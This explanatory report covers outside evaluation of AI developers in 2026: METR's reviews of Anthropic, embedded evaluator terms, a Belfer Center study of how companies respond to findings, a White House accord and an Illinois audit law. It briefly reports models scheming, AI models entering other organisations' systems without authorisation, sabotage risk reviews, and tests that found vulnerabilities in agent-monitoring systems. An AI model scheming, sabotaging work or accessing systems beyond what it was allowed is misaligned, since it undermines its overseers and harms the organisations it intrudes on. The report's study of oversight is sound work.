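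## Outside reviewers inside Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

In early 2026, METR checked documents that Anthropic had written about its own models. By autumn, METR's staff were working inside the company and reading its unpublished data. They gained more freedom to publish, but Anthropic still decided what to do about their findings. OpenAI made agreements with four evaluators in November.

### METR's review of the February risk report

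Anthropic publishes Risk Reports, in which it argues for each type of danger that the risk from its models is low. The February 2026 report has a section on automated research and development (R&D). If AI could take over scientific work, including work on AI itself, dangerous discoveries might come faster than people could prepare for them. Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe of this kind was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models, because Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Most of the company's tests of independent work had become too easy to measure this, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

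METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but not the argument for it. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several faults with the survey. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who put the chance at 1% would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at 45%, so even a unanimous result could not show that the chance was very low. One table also covered abilities "that we don't expect to see", a phrase METR thought might steer employees towards reassuring answers.

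Five employees at first chose something other than "Unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressured them strongly, but it saw only summaries of the exchanges. It warned that employees may find it harder to give a worrying answer in conversation than on a form.

METR also found gaps in the reasoning. Anthropic treated AI research as an early proxy for other fields, reasoning that a model unable to automate AI research would pose little risk of automating, say, weapons research. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument, ideally with evidence. Anthropic had also ruled out only full automation. METR pointed out that progress could still speed up enormously if AI carried out every experiment and people only chose the direction of research.

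METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because of evidence from outside the report. Its own tests supported that conclusion, and the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it had substantially automated a dangerous field of research. METR wrote that it would likely have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only had Anthropic's evidence. The evidence from public use was not available before the release. METR began its official review on March 6, a month after Anthropic released the model, and published it on May 8.

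### Two corrections out of nine criticisms

METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on March 25 and a draft review on April 14. On April 27 it delivered two reviews. The original assesses the report as it stood then, and the updated review accounts for revisions METR expected Anthropic to make in response. Comparing them shows which criticisms METR expected Anthropic to address by changing its text.

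| METR's criticism | METR's rating | Updated review |
|---|---|---|
| The report counted a missing survey answer as a "no" | Significant | Dropped |
| The report left out the word "modest" when describing the survey | Minor | Dropped |
| Anthropic gave no argument for using AI research as a proxy for other fields | Significant | Kept |
| Research could speed up dangerously without full automation | Significant | Kept |
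| The lowest survey answer covered everything from 0% to 50% | Significant | Kept |
| Employees may misjudge how AI affects their work | Significant | Kept |
| Following up with employees could bias their answers | Minor | Kept |
| The survey's wording could bias answers | Minor | Kept |
| Only 16 people responded | Minor | Kept |

One of the five employees whom Anthropic had contacted never directly said that the chance was below 50%, but Anthropic included that person when it reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold. METR wanted the report to state that fifteen employees had put the chance below 50% and one had not answered directly. The other correction was to add the word "modest", which the survey had used to describe the software improvements. By leaving it out, Anthropic had slightly overstated the result.

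Anthropic could make both corrections by editing a sentence. Addressing the other seven criticisms would require a better survey or a stronger argument. METR recommended surveying more people, wording the questions neutrally, and letting respondents either select an option for chances below 1% or enter their own percentage. It also advised Anthropic to report earlier signs of acceleration, such as how efficiently its algorithms used computing power. This advice could improve later reports, but METR did not expect Anthropic to redo the February one.

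METR recommends that readers use the original review. In the updated version, METR reports no issue with how Anthropic presented its evidence and mentions the miscounted answer only in a footnote and an appendix.

METR had used the same method in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. By then Anthropic had supplied a revised text, and METR (2026) promised to update its review if changes in the public version materially affected its opinions. It made a similar promise about the February Risk Report. This lets a developer get credit for a correction before publishing it, while the evaluator can withdraw that credit if the correction falls short.

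### The disagreement over the August risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report. The threshold comes from the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework, whose latest version took effect in July. Anthropic calls it "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment of Anthropic. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, paraphrases the threshold as two conditions, both of which must hold:

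- Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research.
- AI's automation of that research is a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

This threshold covers acceleration short of full automation, which METR had said the February argument did not account for. Anthropic may have had its own reasons for the change, though.

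Anthropic said publicly in August that it had not reached the threshold. According to a news item carried by the brokerage Webull, the company said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code going into its products, and that AI had sped up its research significantly but had not yet doubled its pace. It rated the risk from automated R&D as low, but said it was less confident than before because its most concrete tests no longer registered increases in capability.

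METR also read a private version of the report, in which Anthropic was less sure. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". With a threshold at two, readers of the public version would have concluded that Anthropic was below it, without knowing that the private version left this uncertain.

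In November, METR published its own conclusion that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but that they had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold. These judgments are compatible because such a threshold is useful only if models reach it before the danger becomes serious, while there is still time to add precautions.

### METR's estimate of the acceleration

METR published a second document on the same day, about the situation in October. In it, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate concerns well-specified tasks, meaning those with a clear goal and a gradable result. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Most, but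 not all, of the METR team shared the central estimate.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. Since October 2025, the index has risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other assumptions, such as how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, it got ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When it included models from every developer, it got a ratio of 1.4. METR suggested that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to such tests than competitors' models.

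Access to unreleased models affected the result. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that someone who saw only Anthropic's public models could argue that there had been a single jump, followed by progress at the old rate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he explains that recent internal models make that argument untenable and raise the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

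METR then had to judge how much of the acceleration AI had caused. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share.

Cotra concludes from METR's assessment that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Her case is reasonable, but METR and the policy use different baselines. The policy uses the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, whereas METR used the rate from March 2024 to October 2025. Brinsa mentions that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger. If Anthropic had sustained a faster rate earlier, a doubling by METR's measure would be less than a doubling under the policy.

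Whether the threshold has been met also depends on how much of the speedup AI caused. If progress has exactly doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI's contribution alone would have raised progress to about 1.8 times the old rate. This might satisfy the policy as Cotra paraphrases it, since AI is plainly a plausible cause of the doubling, but it would not satisfy a stricter test of whether AI by itself had doubled the pace.

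Cotra also argues that doubling the overall pace of progress would require a much larger increase in what researchers get done. Capabilities depend on computing power and better methods. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, better methods have to arrive perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding those methods takes labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Cotra raises her estimate to about ten times because good ideas get harder to find. Anthropic employees said in informal polls that AI made them about 12 times faster, but METR treated those polls as very loose evidence.

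### Who decides, and what follows from crossing

Anthropic has the final say on whether it has crossed the threshold. According to Cotra, the policy's test is what Anthropic itself observes or expects, so METR's view that a crossing is plausible does not trigger anything. Credible estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9, so the answer depends largely on which estimate is used, and Anthropic makes that choice even though a crossing would burden it.

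According to Webull's item, the threshold triggers additional safeguards. Anthropic had also said in the February report that its Risk Reports would need to be more comprehensive if it became less confident that Opus 4.6 was unable to automate research, and METR agreed. Neither consequence would give METR the power to approve the safeguards or to hold back a model until Anthropic had added them.

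Anthropic's position changed within three months. According to Cotra, the company stated in its S-1 (the document a company files before selling shares to the American public) in the first week of November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR was already working inside the company by then, but the models had also improved, and Anthropic could have reached the same view from its own data.

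### The evidence Anthropic removed

METR had wanted more access for some time. In June, it tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find the upper limit of the model's abilities. METR (2026) wrote that a more confident assessment would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic. For Mythos 5.1 in September, METR received scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire, interviewed one employee, and had access to the model for ten business days.

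The assessment of research speed was much more extensive. From August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined Anthropic's data on training, staffing and the use of AI, and held about fifteen interviews. Anthropic took part voluntarily and could decline individual requests, but METR got more access than it had expected. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

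METR could publish its highest-level conclusions freely. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Cotra points out that the missing parts include the evaluators' reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, they also include the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress. A sceptical reader would most want to check these passages, because the public test scores show faster progress but not what caused it or whether it will last.

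Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Sam McCandlish, a co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, defended them on X. According to Brinsa, he acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the missing details were commercially sensitive and might help competitors speed up their research. He also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

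There is a good safety argument for these deletions. If AI-accelerated research is dangerous, publishing a detailed account of how one company achieved it could make the danger worse. But the same details are valuable trade secrets, so Anthropic would have had reason to delete many of them even if it had no concern about safety. Outsiders cannot tell which reason lay behind a given deletion.

METR wrote that readers would have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal." It partly addressed this by listing the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, although it found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Readers can therefore see which conclusions depend on hidden evidence, but they cannot judge how strong that evidence is, and METR cautioned that much of it had several plausible interpretations. If METR had based a recommendation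 on this evidence and Anthropic had refused to follow it, outsiders would have had little basis for siding with either.

Earlier reviews involved far less redaction. METR said in its spring report on four companies that it had omitted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. Anthropic removed nothing from the February review or the October review of its misalignment section. But the October reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal Risk Report, so they had less confidential information to reveal. A lack of redactions may mean only that the reviewers saw little. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions in the November assessment but accepted them as a condition of having it, and he urged Congress to subpoena the full version.

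### The terms at both companies

Anthropic's control over what METR published weakened during the year. Anthropic had a general right to veto METR's review of the February report, though METR said it hoped to limit such control to redactions. For the Mythos 5.1 evaluation in September, METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text (METR, 2026). The review that Jurkovic and colleagues published on October 20 was still subject to a veto because METR had agreed to do it before the new terms existed.

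Anthropic announced those terms on October 15. It gave six METR employees company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that the company cannot veto what they publish. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic said it wanted evaluators to understand its systems as well as the company does.

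OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI had signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit that builds tools for studying AI systems), and Goodfire (a company that studies the inner workings of models).

| Arrangement | Access | The developer's power over publication | Must the developer answer or adopt recommendations? |
|---|---|---|---|
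| METR's October review of Anthropic's misalignment section | Anthropic's internal Risk Report | Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it | No known duty to do either |
| METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic, August to October | Internal data and staff interviews, with some requests open to refusal | Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had | No known duty to do either |
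| Employee-like access for METR at Anthropic, announced October 15 | Internal tools, company equipment and workspace for six people | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions | No known duty to do either |
| OpenAI's November agreements with four evaluators | A scope agreed with each evaluator | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays | No known duty to do either |

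The new terms make it harder for a developer to suppress an unwelcome conclusion. Under a veto, the public might never have learned that METR thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed its threshold. A redaction right gives the developer less control than a veto, but how much less depends on its scope. A right to redact "any non-public information" could cover nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns, whereas a narrow right would protect only certain kinds of secret. The November assessment shows the risk, because Anthropic left METR's conclusions alone but still removed most of the best evidence for them.

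OpenAI's right to request publication delays could matter most just before a release. If an evaluator recommends another week of testing but agrees to OpenAI's request to wait a month before publishing, customers will learn of the recommendation only after they have started using the model. A delay would matter less for a general review of the company's practices.

Neither company is known to have promised its embedded evaluators that it would answer each recommendation in writing, let alone adopt any. OpenAI did something close to this for gpt-oss when it reported which recommendations it had followed, so written answers are feasible. Anthropic answered METR's questions and was expected to correct two passages of its February report. In both cases, the company decided how fully to respond.

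Access can also be much narrower than an embedded assessment. METR's *Updates* page describes an exercise, published in October 2026, in which one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. In March, METR published the results of a similar three-week exercise at Anthropic, in which one person tested only some of the company's monitoring and security systems.

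### Whether METR can restrain Anthropic

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September that embedded evaluators would verify whether the company kept its safety commitments and would report incidents. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, though the supervisors have government backing.

Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority over the company that Anthropic cannot revoke. He quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. He argued that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

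Under Anthropic's standard for independence, which is mainly about money and control, evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR takes no payment from Anthropic and, according to its *Updates* page, raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it should be able to hire more people. But a rule about money does not address friendships, and METR depends on Anthropic for access whatever its budget.

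Gyges wrote before Anthropic gave up its veto and before METR published its conclusion about the threshold. That conclusion is evidence against the idea that METR is too close to Anthropic to contradict it in public. It does not affect his point about authority, because Anthropic could ignore METR's advice, and nothing in the terms made public so far would stop it from ending METR's access.

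## How often companies publicly respond: the Belfer Center study

Anthropic and OpenAI both wrote publicly about the outside advice they received on Claude Opus 4 and gpt-oss, but two cases can't show how often evaluators' work leads to changes. Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler looked for a wider pattern in their study *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which the Belfer Center, a policy research centre at Harvard, published on November 18, 2026. They gathered evaluators' published findings and searched the public record for signs that companies or policymakers had acted on them. Companies had publicly documented a specific, proportionate response to only 25 of the 179 findings that met the study's criteria for significant risk.

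### From 1,120 findings to 179

The researchers started with 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. These reports contained 1,120 distinct findings.

| Stage | Findings | Share of the stage above |
|---|---|---|
| All distinct findings | 1,120 | |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that may pose a credible safety hazard | 211 | 19% |
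| Findings that also met the significant-risk criteria | 179 | 85% |
| Findings without a specific, proportionate and publicly documented company response | 154 | 86% |

The first screening step removed 909 findings, most of those excluded. It kept only findings that were empirical, unfavourable, and about an identifiable model or developer. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) notes, for example, that the UK AI Security Institute once published results for four leading models without naming them. Outsiders can't check what a developer did about an anonymous result, however alarming it is.

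The finding also had to point to a hazard under developers' own public safety frameworks. This makes the count harder for companies to dismiss, because the industry has said it takes these hazards seriously. But these frameworks usually call for precautions only once a model reaches a certain level of danger. If an evaluator shows that a model gives some useful help with virology, the developer might reasonably conclude that the help falls short of that level, and its policy would then require no new safeguard.

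The significant-risk criteria may have removed some findings of this kind, but they excluded only 32 of the 211. The Belfer Center researchers set the criteria in advance, so they could not adjust them later to produce a more striking percentage.

Judging how serious a finding is can be difficult even with good criteria. *Audit Cards* (2025), which Casper co-wrote, reviewed 20 evaluation reports and found that many left out context that readers need to interpret the results. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry group, similarly complains that outside results are hard to compare without technical standards. A percentage of findings counts each one equally, whether it concerns a trick that gets past one safety filter or a model's ability to break into computer networks.

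### What counted as a response

The researchers defined a company response as a specific mitigation, such as a model change, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The mitigation had to be proportionate to the risk, and the company had to document it publicly and explicitly attribute it.

OpenAI's work with the British and American government institutes meets the definition fairly clearly, because OpenAI described the changes it had made to its monitoring and enforcement and named the institutes as having prompted them. If OpenAI had said only that it was always strengthening its safeguards, readers could not have connected any change to the institutes' findings.

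Apollo's work on Claude Opus 4 is harder to classify. Anthropic described specific changes to the model's training, but also said its own staff had seen much the same behaviour. One coder might count the changes as a response to Apollo, while a stricter one might say Anthropic had attributed them to its own findings.

Apollo's finding in June that the released model still schemed would probably count as having no response. Anthropic is not known to have credited a later mitigation to that result. It may well have used the result when it trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, but an uncredited use would not count. (These are applications of the published definition, and the researchers may have classified the cases differently.)

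The study defines "response" more narrowly than people usually do. If a company published ten pages explaining why an evaluator's test was faulty, the finding would still lack a response, because the company had not mitigated anything. The 154 findings could therefore include some that companies disputed in public, some that they answered vaguely, and some for which they made a change that the researchers thought too small.

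Companies sometimes have good reason to dispute a result. OpenAI observed in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), published six months before the study, that many earlier evaluations had treated models like chatbots, prompting them as a user with a question would. Such a test may be a poor measure of a model that works for hours with software tools. If it exaggerates a danger, the right response may be to correct the test rather than the model.

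A finding also doesn't necessarily come with a recommendation, so the 86% is not the rate at which companies reject advice. It can't be compared with OpenAI's adoption of 8 of METR's 17 recommendations on gpt-oss either, because most of those were for better tests rather than mitigations.

### How many fixes could be missing from the record

The result is fairly robust to coding errors. If the researchers had wrongly rejected or overlooked a response in one in ten of the 154 cases, the share without a documented response would still be about 78%. They would have had to miss at least 65 responses for most cases to have a documented one.

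Private fixes create much more uncertainty. The 25 documented responses are a minimum if the companies described them honestly. In principle, companies could also have acted on all 154 other findings without telling anyone, so the share of findings that led to action could be anywhere from 14% to 100%.

Narrowing that range would require knowing how often companies publicly credit an evaluator when they fix something. If they did so half the time, the 25 credited fixes would imply about 50 fixes in total, or 28% of the 179 findings. If they did so one time in five, the total would be about 125, or 70%. Both rates are guesses, and the study's percentage is compatible with either.

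Companies may leave many fixes uncredited for several reasons. Describing a new safeguard can help an attacker get around it, and a company's lawyers may not want it to confirm that an earlier model was dangerous. The company may also have found the problem itself or already planned the change. In conventional software, companies commonly publish security notices that identify a flaw, the version that fixes it, and the person who reported it. AI developers have no equally settled custom. Retraining a model can also change thousands of behaviours at once, so it may be hard to tell which finding prompted which change.

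On the other hand, companies get good publicity from describing a fix when they can do so safely, and naming the evaluator has little downside. If developers were routinely fixing what outsiders found, we might expect more than 25 credited examples in over three years. The low count is some evidence of inaction, but weaker evidence on sensitive subjects such as biological weapons, where companies have the best reasons for saying little.

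Some findings may lack a response for reasons other than secrecy or indifference. The last reports in the sample date from August 2026, so companies had about three months to act on them and report what they did before the study appeared. A company may have replaced the model instead of fixing it. The developer of a downloadable model, such as gpt-oss, could not fix the copies already in use.

A company may also never have received the finding directly. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, wrote that many researchers don't report flaws because they lack legal protection and a proper channel for reporting. Others tell only one developer about a flaw that affects several. This excuse is weaker for the findings in the study, which all came from published reports, but the right person at each affected company may not have read them.

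Not all of these explanations mean the public is safer. Secretly fixing a flaw removes the hazard, but the hazard remains if nobody read the report or if the developer cannot recall the flawed model.

A count of safety testing in China has the same weakness, because it also measured what companies had disclosed, which is only a rough guide to what they had done. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies. It could match a published safety result to a specific model for only 31 of them, and only nine of those models had a result available by launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure at all for 813 models, but the companies could have tested them privately.

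### Why an undocumented fix is still a problem

The Belfer Center researchers conclude that there is "limited public evidence" that developers consistently respond in a way that outsiders can attribute and verify. They do not conclude that companies ignored 86% of the findings. Their conclusion is well supported, and private fixes do not refute it.

Suppose an evaluator reports that a model will help users write malicious software if they split the request into small steps, and the developer quietly adds a filter a week later. The model may be safer, but companies and people who rely on it, such as a bank, don't know whether they still need their own protection. Another developer whose model has the same weakness can't learn from the fix, and the evaluator can't check whether the filter blocks the whole method or only the examples in its report.

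Outsiders can sometimes check whether a company fixed a hazard without announcing it, because anyone with access to a public model can repeat a published test. Researchers could do this for a sample of the 154 findings. If most of the hazards had disappeared, that would suggest companies often fix them privately, whereas companies would find it much harder to argue this if most remained.

Retesting can show that a behaviour has stopped, but not that the evaluator's report was the reason. The score may also have improved only because the developer trained its model on the test. Some of the older models are probably no longer available. If an evaluator found that a model had a dangerous skill, its successors will usually be more skilled, so testers would have to check whether safeguards now stop people from using that skill.

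### Forty cases of policy uptake, one of them binding

The researchers also looked for responses from policymakers and documented policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%). Only one case involved binding action. The study's abstract does not identify that case or compare results across companies, evaluators or types of risk.

The figure for binding action is low, but it is probably more accurate than the figure for company responses, because governments generally publish their laws and orders, while companies can change a model in secret. The main thing a search might miss is uncredited influence, such as when lawmakers read dozens of evaluations before passing a statute but cite none of them.

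Governments also had few legal powers over frontier models for much of the period, so a regulator's failure to act on an alarming report doesn't necessarily mean it rejected the finding. This is one reason the researchers compare AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and conclude that formal mechanisms for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up could make companies' responses more consistent.

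### Findings that never reached the sample

The study covers only published reports, and developers influence what evaluators can publish. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), at the time of GPT-5, OpenAI required evaluators to get approval before publishing findings from pre-release tests, but not findings from independent tests of a released model.

These terms make it easiest to publish findings about models that customers already use. Problems that evaluators find before release are often easier to fix, because the developer is still training the model, but the public may learn of them only from the developer's own safety report, if at all. A sample of reports from outside organisations could therefore miss some of the cases in which companies were most responsive.

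Companies' safety reports cite many outside evaluations. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 of these reports and found that 68% were internal, leaving about 166 from other organisations. It covered who carried out and funded the evaluations but not what companies did about the results, so it doesn't offer an alternative to the Belfer Center figure.

The selection can also favour the companies. Stan (2026) reported in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over evaluators' publications because they were worried about trade secrets. If developers hold back findings that embarrass them, the unpublished findings may include serious problems that they have not fixed. The true response rate could then be lower than the published findings suggest.

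Other findings were never made because evaluators lacked the access they needed. GovAI points out that most outside evaluations have not covered developers' live internal systems, so they could not reveal, for example, that a company's staff routinely switch off a safeguard. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) warns that if companies set the terms of evaluation, it will come to serve a narrow purpose that suits them.

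### What companies could record

The study was less than three weeks old in early December. No developer is known to have replied to it, and no one is known to have published a competing count. Companies could test the study's result by listing the findings they received and what they did about each.

GovAI suggests that developers publish which recommendations they will adopt, by when, and who is responsible. For findings without a recommendation, developers could state whether they have fixed the problem, dispute the result, or accept the risk. They could confirm a sensitive fix without publishing its technical details, ideally after the evaluator has repeated the test.

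Longpre and Appel propose a standard form for reporting flaws and a central body that would send each report to every developer the flaw might affect. If that body also recorded the date each company received a report, a company could no longer say it had never heard of the problem, and researchers could measure how long the company took to act.

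## The White House accord and the Illinois audit law

In 2026 two American measures gave outside auditors a role in AI developers' safety work. In September six companies made a voluntary promise to the White House to fix the faults that reviewers find, and Illinois passed a law that will require annual audits from 2028. The promise goes further on paper, because the Illinois law does not require developers to act on an auditor's advice. But Illinois can fine a developer that skips the audit, fails to publish the report or breaks its own safety framework.

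### Four layers and no penalty

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. "Super intelligence" is the term Trump has told federal agencies to use for AI, so the accord covers today's models. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

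The accord takes up one page, plus a page of signatures. It sets out four layers for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and should keep models from hacking other systems or entering them in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it identifies.
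3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the staff who run the controls and from both the internal and external auditors. It makes sure that the company fixes the problems they identify.

If the outside auditor discovers that a company's monitoring software misses most of what its AI agents do overnight, the auditor reports this to the board committee, which must make sure the company fixes the software. Anthropic and OpenAI are not known to have included a similar escalation process, with a promise of action, in their agreements with embedded evaluators.

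The promise covers less than it might seem, because the outside auditor's job is to judge whether the controls work. If the auditor also recommended delaying a new model by a month, the company could say this was advice about a launch and not a fault in its controls. The company's own directors would decide whether that reading was fair.

As Mascellino describes them, none of the four layers involves publishing the auditor's report or sending it to the government. If the committee did nothing about the monitoring software, the public would probably not find out. The company would not face a fine either, because the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Shareholders might sue directors who had ignored a written warning, but they would first have to learn of it and then rely on existing company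 law.

The accord followed a series of incidents in which models reached systems outside their tests. Anthropic had reported four cases of Claude models entering other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord's text mentions that laws or regulations might follow.

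The accord also leaves open who may act as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not say what qualifications auditors need, what counts as independence, or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire a firm that had helped design its controls, or agree on a scope that left out its biggest risks, and still say it had kept its promise. The gap is real, though Desai's company sells AI audits and would benefit from strict rules about who may perform them.

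### The December deadlines

The accord had no dates until December 3, when the six companies met the Super Intelligence Force, the administration's AI task force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what each company agreed to do.

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form the internal team |
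| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The last commitment is the weakest because each company only "will aim to" have the committee meet by that date, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan also notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

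The board committees may therefore have little to review in January. An auditor hired on December 31 would have one month before the meeting, and might spend it without standards to check the controls against, because the standards are due on the same day. METR needed 11 weeks to assess just the speed of AI research at Anthropic. The companies could still easily meet the hiring deadline. The accord accepts an "auditor or evaluator", so Anthropic and OpenAI could probably name organisations that already work with them.

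It is unclear what the task force would do about a missed deadline. In October it told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But it has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026).

The administration may have informal influence instead. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes government approval before a model's release as, in effect, the administration's current approach. A company that needs the administration's goodwill to launch its next model has a practical reason to keep a promise that no court would enforce. Outsiders can't easily tell how strong that reason is, or whether officials would use their influence if a company left a fault unrepaired.

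### What the Illinois auditor checks

The Illinois law passed with support from both parties, by 52 to 5 in the state Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026. Illinois was the third state to regulate frontier developers in this way, after California and New York. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) describe the annual audit as a significant step beyond the other two states' laws.

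The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, applies its audit rule to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The Act covers catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control.

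From January 1, 2028, Section 10 of the Act will require each large developer to write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including:

- how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and tests for them
- which precautions it applies when it finds such capabilities
- how it uses third parties to assess risks and precautions
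- how it reviews those assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company.

The developer supplies the content. Illinois does not set the thresholds or specify which precautions are good enough.

From the same date, the developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance with Section 10. That section requires a developer to follow its own framework, so the auditor has to check the company's promises as well as the state's rules. The audit also covers the safety reports the developer publishes with new models, the summaries of internal risks it sends to the state, and whether its public statements about the framework are misleading. The Act's rules on reporting safety incidents and protecting whistleblowers are in other sections, so the required audit doesn't cover them.

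The Illinois General Assembly addressed some of the gaps that Desai found in the accord. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the audit's result. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards, have experience working with experts in frontier model safety, and disclose any conflicts of interest. But the state does not license auditors or keep a list of approved ones. A firm that had helped write a developer's framework might meet the financial-interest rule, though ordinary auditing standards would make it hard for that firm to call itself independent.

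The auditor gets access to everything "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including the unredacted versions of documents the developer has published. But the developer may make the auditor read sensitive material on its premises, limit note-taking and copying, and require confidentiality.

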